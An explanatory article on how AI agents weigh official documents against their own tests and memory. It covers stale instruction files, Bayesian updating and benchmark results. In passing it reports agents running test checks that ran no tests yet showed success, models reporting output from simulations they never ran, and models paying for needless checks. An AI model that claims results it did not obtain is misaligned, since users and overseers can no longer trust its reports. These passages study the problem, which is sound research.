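# How much AI agents should trust authoritative documents against their own empirical checks

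## What an agent weighs: documents, memory and its own checks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it finishes the task or gives up. Its tools may run code, open files, search the web or send requests to a company's servers. The agent depends on documents to use these tools properly, chiefly manuals, project guidelines and API references. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from others, and an API reference lists those requests and their parameters. Such texts are authoritative documents, meaning that their origin or form marks them as the official account.

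Official documents are sometimes wrong, and an agent can often notice an error by testing the claim. It then has to weigh the document against its own result. Most of the evidence on how much weight each deserves, and how much models give each in practice, has appeared since 2025.

### What the model has in front of it

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) formalize the tool-calling loop in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*. A tool consists of a name n, documentation d, an optional list of parameters p, and the function e that runs when the tool is called. The model receives n, d and p but never e. Given a user's request q and the tool descriptions T, it generates text s by sampling from P(s | q, T). If that text contains a tool call c, the surrounding software runs the function and appends the result r, the tool return, to the model's context. The model then continues by sampling from P(s′ | q, T,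 c, r). The formula conditions the new text on both the documentation and the result, without marking one as a claim and the other as an observation. If the model treats them differently, it does so because of its training or its instructions.

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server lists tools with short descriptions and an agent calls them. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), tool descriptions, the user's input, the model's own reasoning and the tool outputs all share the same limited space in existing implementations. Coding agents add an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which they load at the start of every session. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026)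 found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the instruction file in a user message before the task, while the project's code comes later, as the output of a file-reading tool. Models learn to rank instructions above tool output, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy, and in Xu and Wu's experiment agents mostly followed an outdated instruction file over the code in their context.

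An agent's memory is the knowledge that its model learned in training and can recall without reading anything. Many papers call this parametric knowledge. It is stored in the model's weights and affects a decision by making some continuations more likely than others. The model often also writes what it recalls into its reasoning, and that text then sits in the context alongside the manual and the test result. Stored knowledge carries no date, although none of it is newer than the end of training.

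*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model from decision theory. The environment has a true state that the agent cannot see. The agent keeps a belief about that state, acts on it, receives a partial observation, and updates the belief. Opening a manual page and running a test both give the agent a partial observation rather than the state itself.

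### A payment manual and a receipt for one dollar

Suppose an agent has to charge customers through a payment service whose manual gives the "amount" field in dollars. Before charging anyone, the agent sends amount=100 to the sandbox, a test copy of the service that moves no real money. It gets a receipt for $1.00 instead of the $100.00 expected from the manual.

The ratio is exactly one hundred, which suggests that the field is in cents. If it is, an agent that follows the manual will send 50 for a $50 order and collect 50 cents. If the agent follows the receipt instead and sends 5000, but the live service takes dollars, the customer pays $5,000. A model that has read about many payment services may also recall that they often use the currency's smallest unit. This favours the receipt, but it is knowledge about other services.

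The receipt could also be misleading. The sandbox might run a different version from the live service, or the receipt template might misplace the decimal point. But the call is still an empirical check, an observation the agent makes to test a claim, because the receipt would differ depending on whether the service takes amounts in dollars or cents. A response of only "success" would not have tested the claim, because it would be consistent with either unit.

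Agents do run such empty checks. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small bug to fix in pyflow, a program-analysis project whose instruction file names a test folder that no longer exists. The agents ran the test command listed in the file, which found no tests. The shell still reported success because the agents had piped the output through a program that shows only the last lines. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

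How much an agent can learn from one check also depends on the tool. Hallinan and colleagues separate tools whose behaviour is simple to describe, but whose documentation is inaccurate or missing, from tools that nobody could fully describe, such as a search engine with a complicated ranking method. The amount field is one of the simple ones, so a call or two will probably show how it works, but a single query to a search engine reveals little about how it will handle the next one.

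### Descriptions and rules

"The amount field is in dollars" may be a description of how the service behaves, in which case the receipt can show that it is false. It may also be a specification of how the service should behave. If the company decided that the field would take dollars, merchants built their shops on that promise, and a programmer got it wrong, then the receipt has exposed a bug, and the service should be fixed to match the manual.

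Whether the manual or the service is at fault makes little difference to predicting the next call, because the receipt is better evidence of what the sandbox will do either way. But it makes a large difference to what the agent should do afterwards. If the manual describes the service wrongly, multiplying by one hundred is correct, and someone should fix the manual. If the service is violating its own specification and the agent multiplies by one hundred without telling anyone, every customer will pay a hundred times too much once a programmer repairs the service.

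Xu and Wu distinguish between rules and descriptions in instruction files. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so an agent cannot refute it by looking at the code. If nobody on a project runs the tests, people are breaking the rule. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, and an agent can check it by opening the files. A line's grammar does not reliably show which kind it is. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, yet Xu and Wu argue that it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. A sentence phrased as a description can also serve as a rule. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found a trading tool that is described as requiring a user's explicit approval for each order, while its code submits the order immediately. The sentence is false as a description, but most users would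 still want the code changed to match it.

*Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) describes a test by Ed-douibi and colleagues of 91 API references written in OpenAPI, the standard machine-readable format. For 40% of them, a client that followed the reference correctly got errors from the real API. Some of the errors came from the references and some from the implementations, so an agent that finds such a disagreement cannot assume it knows which one is wrong.

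### How honest documents go wrong

A document can mislead an agent in several ways even if no attacker has planted text in it to steer the agent (prompt injection), and any of these could affect the payment manual.

- It may be stale: once correct, then overtaken by a change in what it describes. The service took dollars until an update switched it to cents. The test command in pyflow worked until July 2026, when the tests moved to another folder, and the old line survived two later edits of the file. Busy projects are not immune. Xu and Wu report that after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file went on telling agents for 13 days that the dashboard used version 18.

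- The author may have been mistaken from the start. Shi and colleagues found a tool with a description offering local weather forecasts and code that looks up exchange rates. More often the description promises a feature that the code lacks, perhaps because the developer meant to add it.

- The wording may be ambiguous. A manual that defines "amount" as "the sum to charge" is true in dollars and in cents. One real tool has the description "Process some data", and all it does is put two inputs into a fixed sentence.

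- The document may be right about another version. An agent reads the page for version 1 of the service and calls version 2. Software libraries change this way constantly: SciPy, a scientific library for Python, removed its own histogram function from its main namespace and sent users to the one in NumPy, so an older SciPy page is accurate for an older SciPy. Stored knowledge fails in much the same manner, as a manual for whatever versions were current before training ended.

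- It may be silent on a condition. "Amounts are in cents" works for dollars and leaves out yen, which have no smaller unit in use. Some silence comes from the format. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications* cites a survey of 40 real APIs by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, in which four out of five had dependencies between parameters that OpenAPI cannot formally express. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) makes the general point that the format covers an API's structure and leaves out its behaviour, including how fields relate to one another.

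### How often they are wrong

Xu and Wu cite two figures that circulate about instruction files. In 441 company repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first committing them. In 356 public repositories, a checker flagged 23.0% as having instruction files that refer to code that no longer exists. The original studies support both numbers, but only a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from them.

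The 73.8% is a share of files and comes from Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. The study covers 441 repositories belonging to 27 companies. Only 217 of the repositories held any such file, with 1,046 files in all. The change history covers about 14 months, to February 2026, so a file created in January 2026 had only a few weeks to be revised. Other counts are lower. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58.45% of 6,145 agent configuration files had a single commit, and two thirds of the files were less than six months old. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed. All three numbers reflect either neglect or how new the files were, and an unchanged file may still be accurate.

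The 23.0% is closer to a measure of error. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran a checker built for ordinary project documentation, unmodified, on 612 instruction files. It looked for names, such as those of functions and files, that were in the code when the instruction file first appeared but are now gone. It flagged 82 of the 356 repositories (23.0%), but only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were flagged as stale, and the typical affected repository had just one. One of the two researchers inspected 50 flags by hand and judged 32 genuine. Discounting at that rate would lower the 23.0% towards 15%, while including references that developers added in later edits, which the method misses, would raise it again. Treude and Baltes call the figure a "feasibility signal". It also covers only names that vanished, so it excludes errors such as a wrong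 unit, like dollars for cents.

For comparison, *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) examined documentation that people wrote for people. It found at least one outdated reference in 265 of 991 popular GitHub projects (about 27%) and in 101 of 2,277 Google projects. Instruction files seem to go out of date at roughly the same rate as earlier documentation.

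There is better data on the accuracy of tool descriptions, because researchers can compare each description with the code behind it. Shi and colleagues used a language model to make this comparison for 19,200 tools on 2,214 MCP servers. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of tools had no description. The 8.27% of servers with three or more mismatches accounted for 60% of the cases. The most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4%, was a described feature that the code lacked.

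The true rate is probably somewhat higher than the headline figure. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that their detector had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms in the first group and 5 misses in the second. The detector passed about 15,000 tools in total, so the same miss rate implies nearly 400 undetected mismatches. Correcting for both kinds of error gives around 13% of the tools that have a description, but the margin is wide because the estimate rests on five misses.

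*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the faults closest to the one in the payment manual. Of 10,831 MCP servers, 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 left out what the tool returns. Nearly a third of servers would therefore have errors of meaning.

For API references, the 40% that Ed-douibi and colleagues found is a rough upper limit because it includes faulty implementations, though it also leaves out disagreements that didn't produce an error. *From REST to MCP* (2025), which generated agent tools automatically from OpenAPI documents, found that a parameter's declared type rarely differed from the type the live API accepts, at 0.2%. A server tends to return an error when the type is wrong, but a type check can't detect an amount given in cents instead of dollars, because both are numbers.

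Errors that an API doesn't report are the more worrying ones for an agent. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong name for a search filter, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven answered at least one mistake with a success status and a wrong result. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for everything, which was up to 691 times too large. The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine real APIs in which they had altered one filter name, and the agents' answers were wrong in 89.8% of runs. Because the researchers planted the error, this figure measures the effect of one bad line, not how common bad lines are. An agent can usually detect an ignored filter by changing its value and seeing whether the count changes, a simple test that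 caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names.

### What documents are worth

It is still reasonable for an agent to rely on documents. Even on the corrected estimate, nearly nine in ten tool descriptions match their code, and an agent without documentation has to guess.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The researchers built working replicas of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and tested nine models from 2025 on 224 tasks, such as creating a shared calendar and finding a time when a colleague is free. They compared the state of the service before and after each task, and an agent passed if it had made every required change and no others, regardless of the steps it took. Each model worked under three conditions: with no documentation, with the reference for the relevant service, and with the references for all four.

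With the relevant reference, the pass rate rose by 7.0 points. Recovery from parameter errors, where the agent sends a wrong or malformed value, rose by 21.3 points, and the share of runs with invented facts or results fell by 21.2 points. The recovery figure should be read with caution, because agents with the reference may have made different errors that were perhaps easier to correct, and because a language model did the labelling. A second score, which gives partial credit for each required change, rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that documentation helps agents complete simple tasks but helps less with long ones. Adding the three irrelevant references eliminated the small gain in the partial score.

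The average combines a large gain on new requests with a small one on familiar requests. In July 2025 Box introduced a new set of requests, the Hub API, too late for most of the models to have learned it in training. Documentation raised the score by 19.0 points on tasks that needed the Hub API, compared with 3.4 points on the other Box tasks, which use older and familiar requests. The two strongest models gained about 31 points on the new requests and nothing on the old ones.

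Two other studies also suggest that written guidance helps coding models. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked 11 older models to write code for 270 recent changes to Python libraries. Of the examples that adopted the change, 42.55% ran when the models had a short note about it, and 66.36% ran when they had the full documentation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at open-source projects that had begun using coding agents. Code complexity rose by 53% in projects without instruction files or similar configuration and by 27% in projects with them. That comparison is observational, and teams that write such files may simply be more careful.

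So documents help most when the model knows least about the subject, which is also when it can't use its memory to spot a document's mistakes. An agent with no prior knowledge of the payment service has the strongest reason to read the manual, but nothing it learned in training would make it question "dollars", so the sandbox call is its only independent source.

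## How much trust is right

The payment agent's manual gives the amount field in dollars, but a sandbox receipt points to cents. The agent can use probability theory to work out how far the receipt should lower its trust in the manual, and decision theory to work out whether the test was worth running. Together, the two theories provide a standard for judging what models do in the same position.

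### What one receipt should change

Let M be the claim that the manual is right about the unit, and let R be the contrary receipt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of M once the agent has seen R:

P(M | R) = P(R | M) × P(M) / [P(R | M) × P(M) + P(R | not M) × P(not M)]

The agent has to estimate three probabilities, and the values here are only illustrative. P(M), its trust in the manual before the test, is 0.95. P(R | M), the chance of a $1.00 receipt if the manual is right, is 0.02. Such a receipt could appear if, for example, the sandbox runs another version. P(R | not M), the chance of that receipt if the manual is wrong, is 0.90 rather than 1 because whoever built the sandbox may have copied the manual's mistake.

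Of 1,000 such manuals, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The agent would get a contrary receipt for 19 of the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones. Only 19 of those 64 manuals are right, so after seeing a contrary receipt, the agent should lower its trust from 0.95 to about 0.30.

The odds that the manual is right start at 19 to 1. The receipt multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.02/0.90 or 1/45, which leaves 19 to 45. The test affects the odds only through this ratio. A response of only "success" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

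The agent's initial trust in the manual also matters. The corrected error estimate for tool descriptions, around 13%, would suggest starting at 0.87, and one contrary receipt would then lower that to 0.13. An agent that starts at 0.99 ends at 0.69 and should still think the manual is probably right. What the model recalls about other payment services should lower its initial trust in "dollars" before it runs anything.

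An agent that starts with a probability of exactly 1 learns nothing from the receipt, because Bayes' rule can't lower it. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study the related problem of evidence that none of an agent's theories can explain. Their model agent then falls back on a further set of beliefs.

### Running the same test twice

A second contrary receipt, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 1/45 again. The odds become 19 to 2,025, and trust in the manual falls to about 0.01.

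This step assumes that the results are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) state with their version of the rule in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. This means that if we already knew whether the manual was right, seeing the first receipt would not help us predict the second. Sending the same request to the same sandbox breaks the assumption, because a sandbox that misplaces a decimal point will repeat the error.

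Suppose that a permanent fault accounts for 0.015 of the 0.02 and passing glitches for the rest, and that a sandbox that correctly shows cents will keep doing so. Then about 14 of the 950 correct manuals have a sandbox that gives the contrary receipt every time, as do the sandboxes for the 45 wrong manuals. A second contrary receipt rules out little except a glitch, so trust in the manual falls only from 0.30 to 0.24, and a hundred more receipts would not lower it further.

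To reduce its chance of error further, the agent needs a test that would go wrong for different reasons than its earlier checks. It could charge the company's own card on the live service and read the bank statement, or read the code that handles the amount.

Documents can share faults in the same way. If a tutorial and a code comment both took "dollars" from the manual, they add almost no evidence beyond the manual itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind and Google Research, warns that AI agents could make this worse by producing content that looks like several independent sources and creates a false consensus.

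### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that using dollars when the field is in cents costs the same amount, L, as the reverse mistake. An agent that follows the manual without testing is wrong with probability 0.05. An agent that tests and then goes with the receipt is wrong if the manual is right but the receipt contradicts it (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), or if the manual is wrong but the receipt matches it (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). Its total chance of error is 0.024, so the test is worth up to 0.026L. If a sandbox call costs 50 cents in time and computing, it pays for itself once L exceeds about $19. L should include the losses on every charge that will depend on the answer, so the test is clearly worthwhile for a working shop.

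The test has this value only because its result can change what the agent does. If the agent's trust in the manual is above 45/46, or about 0.978, the manual is still more likely right than wrong after a single contrary receipt. The agent would then follow the manual whatever the receipt showed, so the test on its own has no value.

Unequal losses can have the same effect. On a $50 order, sending 50 when the manual is wrong undercharges the customer by $49.50, while sending 5,000 when the manual is right overcharges by $4,950. After one contrary receipt, the expected loss is 0.703 × $49.50, or about $35, if the agent follows the manual, and 0.297 × $4,950, or about $1,470, if it follows the receipt. The agent should still send 50, even though it now thinks the manual is probably wrong. A second independent receipt would make following the receipts slightly better, with an expected loss of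 $46 against $49 for following the manual.

In practice the agent can also ask someone. Suppose a question costs $5 in staff time and brings a correct answer. Asking about every order would cost more than the $2.48 that the agent expects to lose by following the manual untested. But if the agent runs the sandbox test and asks only when the receipt contradicts the manual, the expected cost falls to $0.57, made up of $0.32 for questions and $0.25 for the wrong manuals that the test misses. The test now saves an expected $1.91, whereas it saved nothing when the agent could only choose between 50 and 5000.

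L also depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. Refunding a $4,950 overcharge leaves only some fees and an angry customer, so the agent can test one real charge before making the other 999. It can't run that kind of test when deleting a database that has no backup. With equal losses, asking is better than acting if it costs less than 0.30L after a contrary receipt, or less than about 0.005L after a confirming one. If L is the loss of all the company's customer records, a phone call may be worth making even after a confirming receipt.

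The statistician I. J. Good gave the general result in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. An agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Write U(a | e) for the expected utility of action a after test result e. The two policies then compare as follows:

without the test: max over a of Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

with the test: Σ P(e) × max over a of U(a | e)

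The second line can't be smaller, because an agent that picks the best action for each result does at least as well as one that picks a single action for every result. The lines are equal when the same action is best after every result, as with the $50 order before asking was an option.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent updates correctly. Suppose an agent starts with 0.99 trust in the manual but overreacts to evidence, believing any receipt that contradicts the manual. The free test then roughly doubles its error rate, from 1% to about 2.1%.

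The theorem also doesn't establish whether ordinary work will produce any evidence. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented tribe that prays before every dawn, convinced that the sun would otherwise not rise. The tribe takes each sunrise as proof, but it would have to skip a morning's prayer to test the belief. An agent that always sends dollars and reads only the word "success" could go just as long without testing its assumption.

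### Deferring to the manual or weighing it

The discussion so far treats the manual as evidence, but some philosophers hold that a person who recognizes an authority shouldn't weigh its word against other evidence.

The idea comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers that people may do better at what they already have reason to do by following an authority than by working it out themselves. When that is true, the authority's directive replaces their own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them, which Raz calls preemption. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a fine against being late.

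In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the same structure for belief. If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my other reasons on the matter. Zagzebski allows that even a GPS system can be authoritative in this sense, so a manual seems to qualify too.

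The main argument for preemption is about track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version in full and then argues against it. Suppose the authority is wrong less often than I am. If I give its view extra weight but sometimes still side with myself, my error rate drops to the authority's in the cases where I follow it but stays higher in the rest, so I match its record only by following it every time.

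This advice is sound for an agent that can check the manual only against its own memory. Suppose its memory of payment units is wrong 20% of the time, the manual is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the manual is right in 83% of cases, so the agent lowers its expected score each time it follows its memory instead.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green in only about three quarters of the trials, which would make them right 62.5% of the time. An agent that knew 5% of manuals were wrong and overrode 5% of them at random would make the same mistake.

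But Raz's argument applies only when "there is no other relevant information available", and a receipt is relevant information. Following the manual every time gives an error rate of 5%, and going with the receipt gives 2.4%. On track record alone, the agent should defer to the receipt. The argument supports deferring to whichever source errs less, which isn't necessarily the official one.

Lackey makes a similar point about exceptions. Following an authority except when its claim is highly doubtful gives a better track record than always following it, and applying that exception requires looking at other evidence. The argument also doesn't show that the authority's word must replace other reasons, because the track record would be the same if it simply outweighed them.

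Zagzebski replies with the case of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the physician's authority less than her own belief that this is too many, so she can stop treating the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that the prescription looks absurd only in light of everything else the patient knows, which preemption is supposed to have set aside, and that comparing the two "just sounds like weighing". Likewise, an agent can't notice that the $1.00 on the receipt discredits the manual unless it treats the receipt as evidence.

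Arnon Keren accepts preemption but, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), doubts that Raz's justification carries over from action to belief. Someone deciding about shares either sells or doesn't, but a believer can also suspend judgment. Keren argues that suspending judgment is sometimes the better response to a disagreement with an expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that one should then do the same. This reply works for a careful expert, but the word "dollars" in a manual looks equally certain whether someone checked the line yesterday or nobody has looked at it since the last update.

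Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. This approach suits a description such as "the amount field is in dollars", but a manual makes a poor advisor. Lackey expects an expert to be able to answer questions and challenges, and objects to an oncologist who passes on a colleague's diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it. Most lines in a manual similarly make a claim without giving the reasons for it.

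Weighing a document against one's own judgment works less well when the document sets a rule. If a trading tool requires the user's approval for each order, an agent that weighs this requirement against its own confidence in the order misunderstands the requirement. The red light is a better comparison here. Preemption is also useful for an agent that weighs evidence badly, like the one whose errors doubled when it looked at free evidence.

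### How close models come

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models can do Bayesian updating. In their ProteinWorld task, a model identifies a protein from a series of experiments. The proteins are invented, so the model can't rely on memory, and the prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact distributions behind each result. The researchers compared the model's stated probabilities with the correct ones, and its success with that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. They also used a game of twenty questions about animals, checking each model's updates against its own judgments of how likely each answer was.

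Without written reasoning, all five open models ended up assigning the true answer over 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal agent did on both tasks. Reasoning closed most of the gap for the three models that support it. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, these three models' probabilities were almost exactly right, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout.

A harder version of the problem requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set it up correctly, but its answers were far off when it couldn't run code. Filbry and colleagues describe models reporting the output of simulations they had never run. With Python, Gemini matched the ideal agent.

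Consistency between sessions was worse. The researchers asked three models for probabilities of related events and checked for contradictions, such as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes 0.6 and 0.5. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, nearly every combination of model and probability rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. An agent that starts a new session each day may therefore need a written record of how much it trusted the manual the day before.

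*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested models' decisions as well as their beliefs. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner over three stages and chooses, for example, whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The prompt states every probability and cost, so the researchers could compute the action with the lowest expected total cost at each point.

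One scenario resembles relying on a manual that may be out of date. A partner has a 0.70 probability of being good at a type of job, and succeeds 90% of the time if good and 30% if not. One success raises the probability that the partner is good to 0.875. Then a software change has a 0.40 probability of resetting the partner's ability at random, with good and bad equally likely, which lowers the probability to 0.725. A failure on the last job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected loss of 3.18, slightly below the 3.50 fee for a guaranteed backup. If the first job had failed, the expected loss would be 5.88 and the backup would be the better choice. The first result is still useful evidence after the update, but the model has to work out how much weight to give it.

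| Model | Best decisions | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a model can meet the standard when the numbers are in the prompt. The other models' errors were mostly checking too much. The last two columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model could test one of two partners before starting work. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been useless even if free. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046.

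The same models could overlook evidence available through the work itself. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 always bought the worthwhile audit when the prompt offered one. When it could learn the same thing by choosing how to divide the work, it always took the option that was cheaper in the short run.

Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities at each stage in 24 of the scenarios, but this did not reliably fix their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six wrong decisions but changed five right ones to wrong, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four and changed three to wrong. These counts are small, and the researchers ran each scenario only once per model.

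The hardest part of the payment problem is estimating how reliable the manual and the sandbox are, and both studies leave it out. No one tells the agent that the manual is right with probability 0.95 or that the sandbox misleads 2% of the time, so it has to estimate those figures itself. Neither study included an official document that might sway such an estimate.

Marchal and colleagues propose that agents show such estimates. In their framework, which is not an experiment, an agent should be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong, and honest about the limits of what it knows. Competence includes keeping its facts current and judging how reliable a source is. To be open to correction, an agent should be able to say, when asked, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion. The payment agent could report that the receipt had lowered its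 trust in the manual to 0.30, and that a live charge appearing as $100 on the bank statement would change its mind.

Such a report helps only if it states the weights the agent actually used to decide. Marchal and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning may be an after-the-fact rationalization, and they look to research on models' internal workings for a way to check. Until that research provides one, a user can test the report by changing the receipt and seeing whether the agent's action changes.

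## When a document contradicts what the model already knows

An agent that can't test a manual may still be able to compare it with what its model learned in training. For example, the model may recall that a payment service takes amounts in cents, while the manual specifies dollars. Researchers call such a disagreement between stored knowledge and the context a knowledge conflict. Early experiments on these conflicts seemed to contradict each other, because models ignored the document in some and accepted almost any claim in others.

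### How researchers build a conflict

The basic experiment has three steps. The researchers ask a model a question without any document and record its answer. They then write a passage that supports a different answer, put it in the context and ask again. Finally, they count how often each answer wins. The usual score is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, define as:

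memorization ratio = m / (m + d)

Here m is the number of answers that match the model's memory, and d is the number that match the document. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither. If 20 of a model's 100 answers match its memory, 30 match the document and 50 match neither, its ratio is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, although only 20% of its answers match its memory.

It is hard to record what a model believes because it may give an answer once and drop it when the prompt changes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had each model write a paragraph supporting its own answer, then asked the question again with that paragraph as the only evidence. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 short factual questions, between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model, and the researchers discarded those questions. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*,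 counted an answer as a belief only if the model kept to it under every phrasing they tried and also rejected the alternative.

These checks don't show whether the belief is true. GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong from memory, and Xie and colleagues kept its wrong answers in the experiment. A high memorization ratio may therefore mean that a model is rejecting false documents or correct ones.

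### Stubborn readers and credulous chatbots

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. One passage reported that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and the model still answered "Germany". Most of their tests used T5, a language model that predates chatbots, which they had trained to answer questions from a passage.

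T5 went back to its original answer in up to 20% of cases after training on a set of search queries, and in up to 75% after training on questions about news articles. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions like those seen in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

Xie and colleagues got the opposite result with chat models. They asked ChatGPT to write a new passage arguing for the false answer instead of swapping a name. When the models were given two such passages and none supporting their own answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Both models kept their own answers far more often with swapped-name passages.

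Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. If a swap makes London the capital of the USA, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument, a clue to the original answer. A coherent passage can still be unbelievable. One of their passages makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website as proof.

The comparison is strong because the models stayed the same, but the new passages differed from the swapped ones in more than coherence. The new passages also argued for the false answer, and the researchers kept only those that a separate program classified as supporting it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested a related contrast on 31 open models, using questions such as the capital of a country. In every model, the document's answer was more probable after a fluent passage of about 120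 tokens (word fragments) than after a single false sentence, with a median difference of 0.19.

In a further test, an unrelated paragraph about plant cells separated the single false sentence from the question. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, this raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, the same kind of filler lowered that share. Coherent supporting text generally seems to make models more likely to follow a false claim, but in some models irrelevant text can have just as large an effect.

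Training also affects how much a model relies on a document, and the document's coherence doesn't explain this effect. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training set, its memorization ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model had learned to follow passages that were just as incoherent as before. T5 relied more on memory if its training passages had often lacked the answer. That is reasonable when a source has a poor track record, but T5 did the same in tests where the passage always contained an answer.

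Xie and colleagues also showed models two passages together, one supporting the answer the model remembered and one contradicting it. In the PopQA cases where the model picked one of the two answers, GPT-4 chose the remembered one 65.4% of the time and ChatGPT 43.0%. The researchers call this preference for memory "confirmation bias". But siding with memory is not a mistake in itself here, because two equally reliable passages that disagree cancel out, and an ideal Bayesian agent would go with whatever it thought more likely beforehand. The effect of order is harder to defend. PaLM 2, a Google model, chose its remembered answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 72.2% when it came second.

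### How wrong the document is, and how sure the model is

Both studies measured whether models followed the document or their own knowledge, but an agent also needs to know when to defer to the document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore included cases in which the document was right and the model wrong. They collected over 1,200 questions in six domains: drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in each source document by varying amounts. Numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and years moved by up to a century. Names changed by degrees, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

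| Model | Kept a correct memory against a false document | Adopted the false document | Adopted a correct document over a wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

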